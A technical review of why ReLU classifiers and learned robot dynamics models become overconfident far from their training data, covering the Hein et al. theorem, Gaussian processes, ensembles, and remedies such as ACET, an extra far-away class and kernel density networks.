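# Overconfidence of ReLU networks far from training data, and distance-aware uncertainty methods

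## Learned dynamics models, planners and kinds of uncertainty

A dynamics model predicts the next state of a physical system from its current state and the action applied to it. Robotics researchers often train a neural network to do this on recordings of the real system, then give it to a planner, an algorithm that searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. The network's predictions tend to be good for inputs close to the recordings. For inputs far from them, an ordinary network still outputs a prediction, with no indication that it is a guess. Distance-aware uncertainty methods try to provide that indication by attaching to each prediction an uncertainty that grows as the input moves away from the training data.

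Take a robot arm whose operators recorded only slow motions, with the hand moving at about 0.1 metres per second. The planner has to get a part across the bench quickly, and it proposes a swing at 3 metres per second. *Learning robot inverse dynamics using sparse online Gaussian process with forgetting mechanism* (2022) gives the equation of motion for such an arm:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + ε = τ

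Here q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their speeds, q̈ for their accelerations and τ for the motor torques. M describes inertia, g describes gravity, and ε covers whatever the equation leaves out. The term with C describes the centripetal and Coriolis effects of the turning links, and it grows with the square of the speed. A pendulum is a simpler example. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the force in the rod includes the term mv²/L, for a mass m moving at speed v on a rod of length L. For one kilogram on a one-metre rod, this term is 0.01 newtons at 0.1 metres per second and 9 newtons at 3 metres per second, which is nearly the weight of the mass. The slow recordings therefore contain almost no trace of a force that is large in the fast swing. *Safe Machine-Learning-supported Model Predictive Force and Motion Control in Robotics*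 (2023) similarly notes that friction and Coriolis effects have only a minor influence on a real lightweight arm at small velocities.

A learned model can still work on motions faster than those in its training data. *A Flow Matching Framework for Soft-Robot Inverse Dynamics* (2026) describes a model that computes the actuation a soft arm needs for a desired motion. When a circular path was sped up from 5.0 seconds per turn to 1.2, well beyond the training regime, the simulated arm kept tracking it stably, with a root-mean-square error of about 21 millimetres, or some 5% of the arm's length. This error could be measured because the simulator supplied the true answer. An operator who has only the model's output cannot tell whether the arm will track the next fast motion as well.

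### Dynamics models, rollouts and planners

A dynamics model is a function s' = f(s, a), where s is the current state, a is the action and s' is the next state. For an arm with seven joints, the state might be seven angles and seven speeds, and the action seven torques, so the network maps 21 numbers to 14. Many networks instead predict the change s' − s, including those trained in *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva, 2026). Some authors prefer the term world model, which usually also includes a reward predictor.

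Each prediction by a dynamics model covers a very short time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used steps of 0.01 seconds on most of their simulated tasks, so predicting one second of motion takes a hundred consecutive predictions. This chain is called a rollout, in which ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀), then ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁), and so on. From the second step onward, the network's input includes its own previous output. A small bias in one step therefore shifts the input to the next, and Chua and colleagues warn that such biases can compound quickly. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, list compounding errors among the field's persistent problems.

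The simplest planner that works with a learned model goes by the name of random shooting. From the current state it does the following:

1. Propose a few hundred or thousand action sequences at random.
2. Roll each sequence out through the dynamics model.
3. Score each rollout by adding up the rewards of its predicted states, for instance for closeness to the target.
4. Keep the sequence with the highest score.

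The robot then carries out only the first action of that sequence, measures its new state, and plans again. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) combined it with a neural network, and Rochkoulets and colleagues chose it for their experiments because only the dynamics model is learned. Replanning limits the harm from small errors because each new plan starts from a measured state, but it cannot help when the first action is itself harmful.

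A common refinement, the cross-entropy method, repeats the four steps and samples each new batch of sequences near the best ones from the previous batch. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses 300 sequences per round, keeps the top 30 and runs 30 rounds, which makes 9,000 rollouts for one plan. The method is fast enough for real hardware. In *Back on Track* (2026), Crosby, Wang and colleagues use it to make short corrections when the existing controller of a Franka Panda arm stops making progress. A planning cycle takes 108 milliseconds, and the corrections raised task success from 40% to 60%. They also had to restrict the search, because implausible actions push the model off its training distribution, where its errors can make a bad plan look good. Selecting plans because of such errors is called model exploitation. Sampling only around the controller's own action, in directions common in the recorded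 data, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### ReLU units, logits and the softmax

Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes t, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, t), which is t when t is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of this function has two straight pieces, so the whole network is a piecewise linear function of its input.

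A classifier uses such a network to choose among categories. For each class it computes a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Suppose a network with one hidden unit predicts from the hand's speed v whether the gripper holds its part or lets it slip. The hidden unit outputs h = max(0, v − 1), the logit for "holds" is always 1, and the logit for "slips" is 2h.

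| Speed v (m/s) | Hidden unit h | Logit "holds" | Logit "slips" | Prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | holds, 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | slips, 73% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 18 | slips, 99.999996% |

If the training data stopped at 2 metres per second, no training data supports the last row, yet it has by far the highest confidence. High confidence far from the training data is a proven general property of ReLU classifiers under mild conditions.

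Predicting the next state is a different kind of task. The output is a quantity, such as a joint speed, and not a choice among classes; statisticians call this regression. There is no softmax, and a plain regression network outputs its number with no confidence attached. Chua and colleagues therefore also train networks with two outputs per quantity, a mean μ and a variance σ². For a single quantity, the training loss on an observed next state s' is

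(s' − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises a small variance where errors are large, and the second penalises a large variance everywhere. Together they keep σ² at a sensible value where there are data, but nothing constrains it elsewhere. Chua and colleagues say it is under-appreciated that the variance such a network predicts takes arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, which can disrupt planning.

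### Kinds of uncertainty

A prediction about the arm can be uncertain for two reasons. The system may be noisy. For example, a part pushed across a dusty bench slides further on one try than on the next, and the position sensors jitter. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Nobody has recorded the arm at 3 metres per second, so functions that fit the slow recordings equally well can give different predictions for the fast swing. A few hundred fast recordings would remove this uncertainty.

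Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability can count as either kind of uncertainty, depending partly on the modeller's choice of model class and inputs. If the state leaves out the weight of the part in the gripper, the difference between heavy and light parts looks like noise. If the weight is included, more data can remove the uncertainty this causes. The distinction still matters for planning, because a noisy region calls for wider margins, while an unexplored one calls for more recordings or for staying away.

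An out-of-distribution input is unlike those in the training data. For a dynamics model, the input is the state and the action together, so a familiar posture with an unfamiliar torque counts as out of distribution. So does a pair of joint speeds that the arm has reached separately but never at the same time.

A model is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur. If it gives 90% intervals for the next joint angle, the true angle should fall inside them nine times out of ten. This rate is an average over a set of test inputs, so it can hide failures on some of them. Suppose 94 of 100 test motions are slow and 6 are fast, and the intervals contain the truth for 90 of the slow motions and none of the fast ones. The model then counts as perfectly calibrated at 90%, even though its intervals are wrong on every fast motion. Engineers can repair calibration after training,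 for instance by dividing all the logits of a classifier by one fitted number. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that such repairs improve calibration on familiar inputs but do not by themselves make a model able to recognize unfamiliar ones.

### Gaussian processes and deep ensembles

The Gaussian process is the standard example of a model whose uncertainty rises with distance from its data. It is a probability distribution over functions. Each measurement narrows the distribution to functions that pass near the measured value, and a kernel determines how far the effect of that measurement reaches. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs x and x' as

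k(x, x') = σ² exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²)

where σ² is the variance before any data and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the connection fades. At a distance of one length scale the correlation is 0.61, and at three it is 0.01. A single exact measurement thus leaves 63% of the original variance one length scale away and more than 99.9% three length scales away. If the arm's model has a length scale of 0.1 metres per second and its data stop at 0.2, the proposed swing lies 28 length scales out. The Gaussian process predicts its default value there, usually zero, with the full variance σ².

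However, the variance cannot exceed σ², and engineers usually estimate σ² and ℓ from the same data. A σ² fitted to slow motions may be far too small for the forces in a fast swing. The variance then correctly indicates that the swing is unfamiliar but understates how wrong the prediction could be.

Exact computation with a Gaussian process also takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. An RBF kernel assumes a smooth function, which suits a freely swinging arm better than one that strikes a table. In experiments by Chua and colleagues, a Gaussian process slightly outperformed their neural networks on cart-pole, a small task in which a cart balances a pole, but it was not feasible to run on their three larger tasks.

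A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks, usually five, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Suppose five networks predict the arm's next joint speed. On a slow motion, their predictions might all lie between 0.099 and 0.101 radians per second. On the fast swing, they might be 2.1, 2.6, 1.7, 3.0 and 2.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The spread of the networks' mean predictions serves as the epistemic uncertainty. If every network also outputs a variance, the average of those variances serves as the aleatoric uncertainty. Chua and colleagues also train each network on its own random resample of the data, so that the networks differ more where data are thin.

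In their experiments, ensembles of networks that output a variance did best on every task except cart-pole, and a single network that modelled neither kind of uncertainty did worst. These results support modelling both kinds. They are weaker evidence that the ensemble's spread is accurate far from the data, because averaging five networks also improves the prediction.

Disagreement is a useful warning only if the networks differ enough to disagree. Five networks that make the same mistake will show a small spread around a wrong answer. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members of BatchEnsemble, a variant that uses less compute and in which the networks share most of their weights, learn nearly identical functions and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. They also describe fully separate ensembles as the de facto gold standard, at five times the compute of one network.

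### What a proof about a model covers

These distinctions matter for safety because some of the most ambitious safety proposals rely on models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components: a world model, a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The guarantee holds "with respect to the world model". Suppose the verifier proves that no permitted plan brings the arm within ten centimetres of a person. If the model omits the force that grows with the square of speed, the arm can still hit someone even if the proof is flawless.

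Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this difficulty and require the model to cover every relevant future effect, erring on the side of caution where feasible. Whoever certifies the arm must then know where the model is right. A good average score on test data does not show this, and Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, propose trusting the model only where the disagreement of an ensemble stays below a threshold, and cutting off any rollout that leaves this region. The proof then depends on the uncertainty estimate as much as on the model. They state that their method assumes the networks have enough capacity to represent the real dynamics.

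The first question is what neural networks output for inputs far from their training data, and whether the confidence or variance they attach to those outputs is informative. The second is whether uncertainty that reflects an input's distance from the data is enough to make a model safe to use with a planner, which chooses the inputs itself.

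## Why ReLU classifiers become certain far from their data

As an input moves away from the training data, a ReLU classifier's confidence usually approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction. Their proof makes no assumption about the data, the training method or the network's accuracy. It works because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, some of which extend to infinity.

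### Linear regions

For a given input, each hidden unit is either on, and passes its weighted sum along unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Among inputs that switch on exactly the same units, the network contains nothing nonlinear. With one hidden layer, weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂, the logits for such inputs are

z(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Vx + a

Here D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Row v_k of the slope matrix V = W₂DW₁ gives the change in class k's logit per unit increase in each input. The vector a contains the constant terms. A deeper network has a longer product of matrices but the same final form, Vx + a.

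Inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so it has finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This is because each unit's on/off condition cuts the space along a flat boundary, and the region is what remains after all the cuts. The gripper classifier of the previous section, with its single hidden unit max(0, v − 1), has one region for speeds below 1 metre per second and another for speeds above it.

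Convolutional layers, residual connections and average pooling are linear, and max pooling and leaky ReLU units are piecewise linear. The same description therefore covers networks that use any of these, as Hein and colleagues point out.

### The theorem and its proof

Multiplying an input x by a factor α moves it along a ray that starts at the origin and passes through x. A finite training set lies within some fixed distance of the origin, so a large α takes the input far from all of it. The theorem assumes that no region's slope matrix has two identical rows. Then for almost every x there is a class k with

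p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The proof has four steps.

1. The ray ends in one outer region. Because regions are convex, a ray that has left a region cannot come back to it: the points in between would have to lie inside. The ray therefore crosses each region at most once, and since there are finitely many regions, it must stay in the last one forever.
2. In that region every logit is linear in the scale factor: z_k(αx) = αs_k + a_k, where s_k = v_k · x is the slope of class k's logit along the ray.
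3. One slope is larger than all the others. Two slopes s_i and s_j are equal only if (v_i − v_j) · x = 0. When the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat sheet through the origin, which has zero volume. There are finitely many such sheets, so almost every x avoids them all.
4. Let k be the class with the largest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_k) gives

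p_k(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−α(s_k − s_j) + a_j − a_k))

Every difference s_k − s_j is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability tends to 1.

The formula also shows how far along the ray the network becomes nearly certain, which the theorem itself does not specify. Let g be the gap between the largest and second-largest slopes, and b the largest of the differences a_j − a_k. Once the ray has reached its last region, the total probability of all other classes is at most (K − 1) exp(b − αg). Increasing α by 2.3/g divides this bound by ten. A network with steep slopes outside its data therefore becomes nearly certain within a short distance, while one with shallow slopes may need a very long distance.

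The first two steps hold for regression networks as well, where the predicted quantity itself runs off in a straight line.

### A one-dimensional example and temperature scaling

The smallest case has one input x, two hidden units and two classes, with logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x). For positive x the logits are x and 0, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The last column of the table shows the confidence after dividing both logits by 5.

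| Input x | Confidence | Confidence with logits divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88% |
| 50 | over 99.999999% | 99.995% |

If the training inputs all lie between −3 and 3, the classifier's highest confidence on any of them is 95%. At x = 10, where there are no training data, it is far more confident. The softmax confidence here depends on how far an input lies from the decision boundary at zero, and an input can be far from that boundary just because it is far from all the training data.

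Temperature scaling tries to correct overconfidence by dividing the logits by a fitted number T. In the example, the confidence that used to occur at x now occurs at Tx, so with T = 5 the classifier reaches 99.995% at 50 instead of 10. A larger T moves this point further out. Only an infinite T removes it, and confidence is then 50% everywhere, including on the training data.

Refusing to answer below some confidence threshold does not help either. Any threshold low enough to accept the training input at x = 3 also accepts every input beyond it, with or without temperature scaling. Hein and colleagues likewise conclude that processing the outputs afterwards cannot prevent the problem in ReLU networks in general, because far inputs produce the same outputs as a well-classified training input.

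### Exceptional directions and identical rows

The words "almost every" exclude directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. For instance, if the example had a second input y that the logits ignored, both logits would stay at zero along the y axis and the confidence would stay at 50%. Such directions run parallel to a decision boundary and together have zero volume, so a randomly chosen direction will not be one of them. In directions close to them, confidence still rises, but more slowly. If x grows by only 0.01 for every unit of y, the classifier reaches 99.3% at y = 500.

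The same four steps apply if the ray starts at a training input x₀ instead of the origin and runs in a direction u, with v_k · x₀ added to the constants. This version suits physical systems better, because a robot's angles, speeds and torques are unlikely to all grow in proportion.

The condition that no two rows of the slope matrix are identical can fail. In the gripper classifier, the hidden unit is off at all speeds below 1 metre per second, so both rows are zero there, and the confidence stays at 73% however fast the hand moves backwards. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, but this example shows that a small network can have them in some outer region. Identical rows do not guarantee low confidence, because where two rows coincide and their class slopes are the largest, the confidence settles at a value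 that depends on the constants a, and nothing makes that value low. Hein and colleagues also write that it is completely open how to enforce identical rows during training.

### What remains for images

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually 0 and 1, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training images, and the theorem does not apply to it. Experiments are needed to determine whether image classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar images.

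Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Following the construction in the proof, they generated images of uniform noise and multiplied each one by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images were invalid because they contained pixel values above 1, so the researchers moved them back into the permitted range. On all four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting valid images still received more than 95% confidence.

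Noise that has not been scaled up is a milder test. On blurred and rescaled noise images, the MNIST classifier's average confidence was 46% and the CIFAR-10 classifier's was 83%. A small targeted change to the noise raised both averages to 100%.

### RBF networks fall back to equal probabilities

Overconfidence far from the data is a property of the architecture, and other classifiers do not share it. In an RBF network, each logit is a weighted sum of RBF kernels, which form bumps centred on the training inputs x_l:

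z_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training input all the bumps are close to zero, so all logits are close to zero, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest value of Σ_l |w_kl − w_jl| over all pairs of classes. If

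r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

then every class probability lies between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε. The proof is short. No two logits can differ by more than A exp(−γr²), and the condition on r makes this at most log(1 + Kε). The softmax denominator, divided by exp(z_k), then lies between K/(1 + Kε) and K(1 + Kε), which puts the probability within ε of 1/K.

With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.5. Beyond it, both probabilities lie between 49% and 51%. Making the weights a hundred times as large raises the distance only to 3.3, because the distance depends on A through a logarithm.

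Unlike the ReLU theorem, this theorem gives a definite distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues described finding a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Other uncertainty measures and several networks

Confidence is only one way to express a classifier's uncertainty, and a single network is only one kind of model. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, asked whether other measures, or several networks together, escape the problem. They consider a set of "instances", each a ReLU network with its own weights. The instances can be the members of an ensemble or repeated runs of one network with randomly chosen units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They study four measures:

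- the largest class probability, which is the confidence;
- the class variance, meaning the variance of each class's probability across instances, averaged over the classes;
- the predictive entropy −Σ p̄_c log p̄_c, where p̄_c is the average probability of class c across instances;
- the mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual instances, and which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

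They increase one input feature without limit and hold the others fixed. Under their assumptions, all four measures converge to fixed values, because each instance ends up in one of its outer regions, where the probabilities used to compute the measures converge. If the classes also all have different slopes for the growing feature, each instance's confidence tends to 100%. This extends the theorem of Hein and colleagues to a change in a single feature.

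The fixed value at which an ensemble's uncertainty settles can be high or low. If three members of a five-member ensemble become certain of one class and two become certain of another, the average probabilities settle at 60% and 40%. The entropy and the mutual information both settle at 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, and a sensible threshold would flag the input. If all five become certain of the same class, both measures go to zero, as they do on an easy training input. Far from the data, an ensemble's uncertainty is therefore high only in directions where its members happen to extrapolate to different classes, and going further out does not raise it.

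The theorem assumes that the slope matrix in every instance's final region has no zero entries. Ulmer and Cinà expect violations to be rare, except when decision boundaries run parallel to an axis. In a small two-dimensional example, they found at least one zero entry at about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in one outer region.

Their supporting argument includes the false claim that, in the limit, small changes to any input stop affecting the class probabilities. Logits of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are a counterexample. The slope matrix has no zeros, but the probabilities still depend on x₂ however large x₁ becomes. The main conclusion still holds because, when all logits are linear in the scale factor, the softmax probabilities and the four measures always have limits, whether or not the slope matrix has zeros.

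Ulmer and Cinà plotted a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons of data and found large open areas of constant certainty for a single network and for an ordinary ensemble. These areas were less apparent for an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà accept that out-of-distribution detection could in theory succeed when the model instances are diverse, but argue that it often fails in practice. Bayesian remedies let the uncertainty in the logits grow with distance from the training data.

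### Training for low confidence on noise

The most direct remedy is to show the network unfamiliar inputs during training and penalise confidence on them. Hein and colleagues proposed two versions. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over the training data + λ · average of max_k log p_k(Z) over noise images Z

The second term is smallest when all classes have probability 1/K. With λ = 1, half of every training batch consists of noise images. Each is either a training image with its pixels shuffled or an image with random pixel values, and is then blurred. The second version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first changes each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel value to make the network as confident as possible, then penalises the confidence on the changed image.

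The table gives the average confidence of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. "Adversarial noise" is noise that the researchers changed in this way at test time, using a stronger search than during training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
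| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, 10% is the lowest possible confidence. CEDA reaches it on noise, but a small change to the noise raises the confidence again. Only ACET keeps it low after such a change. Neither method loses much accuracy. The test error was 8.9% for both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.4% for ACET. Confidence also falls on images of house numbers, although the training data included none. Neither method changes the confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but belong to different classes.

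Neither method comes with a guarantee, and the theorem still applies to the trained networks. ACET mostly moves the overconfidence farther from the data. The median factor by which noise images had to be scaled up before the classifier reached 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45 on CIFAR-10 and from 28 to 50 on SVHN. On MNIST it rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, so the classifier effectively never reached that confidence, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. If inputs are unbounded, training on more noise would not solve the problem, because any finite sample of noise has a maximum distance from the data and the network's linear pieces extend beyond it.

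ACET did less well in a later test, even within the range of valid images. In *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, Dey, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied it to a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, which they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They measured how far the network's confidence on unfamiliar images departed from the ideal 10%. ACET cut the average departure on noise from 28 percentage points to 1, but raised it from 87 to 90 on house numbers and from 47 to 57 on CIFAR-100. Dey and colleagues attribute such inconsistency to the methods' dependence on the architecture, the test images and the unfamiliar images used in training.

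### An extra class that wins far away

A second remedy leaves the original logits alone and adds a competitor that grows faster. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give the classifier an additional class for unfamiliar inputs. If G(x) stands for the outputs of the last hidden layer, the ordinary logits are weighted sums of G(x). The logit of the extra class is a weighted sum of the squares,

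z_{K+1}(x) = w · G(x)² + b

with all weights w positive. When the hidden outputs grow in proportion to α, the ordinary logits grow at most like α and the extra one grows like α².

In the one-dimensional example, the hidden output for positive x is x itself. Choosing w = 0.1 and b = −5 gives the extra class a logit of 0.1x² − 5. At x = 5 this is −2.5, compared with 5 for the ordinary class, and the prediction hardly changes. At x = 10 the ordinary class still has a probability of 99.3%. The two logits are equal at about x = 13.7. At x = 20 the extra class has a logit of 35 and the ordinary class 20, so the ordinary class's probability is below one in a million.

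Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of an ordinary class cannot tend to 100% in any network with this extra logit, though it can still settle at 99.99%. They also prove that in ReLU networks, under a condition on the slopes of the hidden outputs, the extra class has the highest probability in the limit in almost every direction. This second result requires hidden outputs that keep growing. Neither result determines the distance at which the extra class becomes the most probable. That distance depends on w and b, which the network learns from an additional set of unfamiliar examples, in this case 300,000 random images.

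Rashid and colleagues created test inputs extremely far from the data by multiplying noise by 10,000 or by moving a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. They set the detection threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. At that threshold, ordinary networks let through 99.4% to 100% of the far inputs, while networks with the squared logit let through none on any of the five datasets. With an extra class whose logit was unsquared, the share let through varied from none to all.

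Squaring made little difference on realistic unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, the unsquared extra class let through 5.7% of them and the squared one 6.0%, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training, so most of the gain evidently comes from the 300,000 additional images. A rival method that fits Gaussian distributions to the hidden outputs also stopped every far input but let through 38% of the realistic ones. Success at extreme distances is therefore poor evidence of success closer to the training data, where most unfamiliar inputs occur.

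Rashid and colleagues also note that layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network for each input, keeps the logits bounded, so networks that use it cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence.

### Gaussian kernels in place of linear pieces

The third remedy removes the linear pieces after training. The method of Dey and colleagues, which they call a kernel density network, keeps the regions of a trained ReLU network but discards the linear functions on them:

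1. Find the regions that contain training inputs, and drop the rest.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the training inputs in each remaining region.
3. For a new input, find the nearest of these regions and evaluate its Gaussian there. Together with the share of each class's training inputs that fall in the region, this gives a density f_y(x) for each class y.
4. Add a small constant c to every density and compute

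p(y | x) = (f_y(x) + c) P(y) / Σ_k (f_k(x) + c) P(k)

where P(y) is the share of class y in the training data.

"Nearest" refers to a measure called the geodesic distance. An activation path picks one unit from each layer, and two inputs agree on a path if each unit on it is either on for both inputs or off for both. The distance is one minus the fraction of paths on which the inputs agree.

Far from the data, every Gaussian density shrinks to zero, so the constant c cancels and p(y | x) tends to P(y). This is the paper's guarantee. It resembles the result for RBF networks, except that the limit is 1/K only if the classes are equally common. If the gripper held its part in 90% of the recordings, the classifier's confidence that the gripper is holding the part tends to 90% far away. This is a defensible estimate without other information, but an engineer who looks only at the confidence will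 not be able to tell that the input is unfamiliar.

In the CIFAR-10 tests where ACET did poorly, the kernel density network's confidence differed from the ideal by 1 percentage point on house numbers, 12 on CIFAR-100 and 3 on noise. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.5%. Fitting took a few minutes on a laptop, while ACET took about two days on graphics processors.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite distance from the training data. Dey and colleagues argue that no guarantee at a finite distance could hold for all training distributions, and offer experiments instead. The method also has to store a Gaussian for every occupied region, and in large networks nearly every training input occupies its own region. For images, they fit the Gaussians to the transformer's output rather than the pixels, so the guarantee covers images whose internal representations lie far from those of the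 training images. If the transformer maps an unfamiliar image close to familiar ones, the method can assign it equally high confidence.

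## How ReLU dynamics models extrapolate

A dynamics model has no softmax, but far from the data its predictions are linear in the input, just as a classifier's logits are. In an outer region, the predicted next state for state s and action a is

f(s, a) = As + Ba + c

with fixed matrices A and B and a fixed vector c. A network that predicts the change s' − s has the same form, with the identity matrix added to A. Both stay linear whatever the real system does.

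The error can be large, as in the example of the one-kilogram pendulum, whose rod carries a speed-dependent force of v² newtons at a speed of v metres per second. Suppose the recordings stop at 0.2 metres per second and the network's last linear piece follows the tangent there, which has a slope of 0.4. At 3 metres per second, the network predicts 0.04 + 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.16 newtons, while the true force is 9 newtons. The error, (v − 0.2)², grows with the square of the distance from the data.

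A rollout applies the linear map repeatedly. If the state is a single number and the outer region multiplies it by 1.05 at each step, a hundred steps multiply it by 131. A factor of 0.95 would instead shrink it to 0.6% of its starting value. The fit at the edge of the data determines whether the state grows or shrinks, and the state of a real arm with friction and motor limits might do neither. Some inputs cannot grow like this. Chua and colleagues give their networks the sine and cosine of each angle, which always lie between −1 and 1, but speeds have no such limit.

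### How soon the predictions become linear

A finite number of regions guarantees only that predictions become linear eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly this happens for a network with one hidden layer that is infinitely wide and trained with squared loss in very small steps. Take a point tv at distance t along a direction v, and move a further distance h. As t grows,

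f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β_v h

where the slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction. The average slope over the extra distance is within ε of β_v once t is of the order of 1/ε.

They then tested ordinary networks with two or four layers on quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots, and sums of absolute values, with inputs of one, two or eight dimensions. For each trained network, they chose 5,000 random directions and recorded about a hundred predictions along each, from the edge of the training range outward by ten times that range. A straight line fitted to these predictions had an R² (the share of variance it explains) above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. A straight line fitted to a parabola over the same stretch has an R² of about 0.96, so the predictions were much straighter than the quadratic functions some of the networks had learned. However, R² over such a long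 stretch can be high even if the predictions bend briefly near the data.

Linear extrapolation is correct when the real system is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough training data that cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, ordinary networks also extrapolated linear functions well under this condition. The error was much larger when one input was constant in the training data or when several inputs were always negative. Robot recordings often have such gaps. For example, if every recording uses the same payload, the data contain no information about the effect of a heavier one.

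*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) expresses this as two requirements: the network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must determine which representable function is the true one. A ReLU network can learn |x| from data on both sides of zero and extrapolate it with almost no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three of them does not teach it the other forty-seven. A ReLU network can also represent a joint that moves freely until it hits a stop, but recordings in which the joint never reaches the stop do not show where the stop is.

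### Variance outputs far from the data

A point predictor gives no warning in any of these cases. An engineer can reject predictions that violate a known physical limit, but the prediction of 1.16 newtons for the fast swing violates no such limit.

Networks that output a variance as well as a mean seem to offer more. The variance has to be positive, so such a network usually outputs its logarithm, log σ², and then applies the exponential function. In an outer region, log σ² is linear in the input, just like the mean. Along a ray with slope β per unit of distance, the stated standard deviation after a distance d is

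σ(d) = σ(0) exp(βd/2)

If the predicted log variance has a slope of −0.5 per unit, the predicted standard deviation falls to exp(−2.5), or about 8% of its initial value, after 10 units. With a slope of +0.5, it rises to about 12 times its initial value. The sign of the slope depends only on the trend of the noise near the edge of the data. If the arm's sensors are slightly less noisy at the upper end of the recorded speeds, the network's predicted uncertainty can keep shrinking as the speed increases beyond them.

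Chua and colleagues saw both outcomes in practice, with variances that occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity. Their remedy limits the log-variance ℓ to a range between ℓ_min and ℓ_max, using the function softplus(t) = log(1 + exp(t)), a smooth version of max(0, t):

1. Replace ℓ by ℓ_max − softplus(ℓ_max − ℓ), which cannot exceed ℓ_max.
2. Replace the result by ℓ_min + softplus(result − ℓ_min), which cannot fall below ℓ_min.

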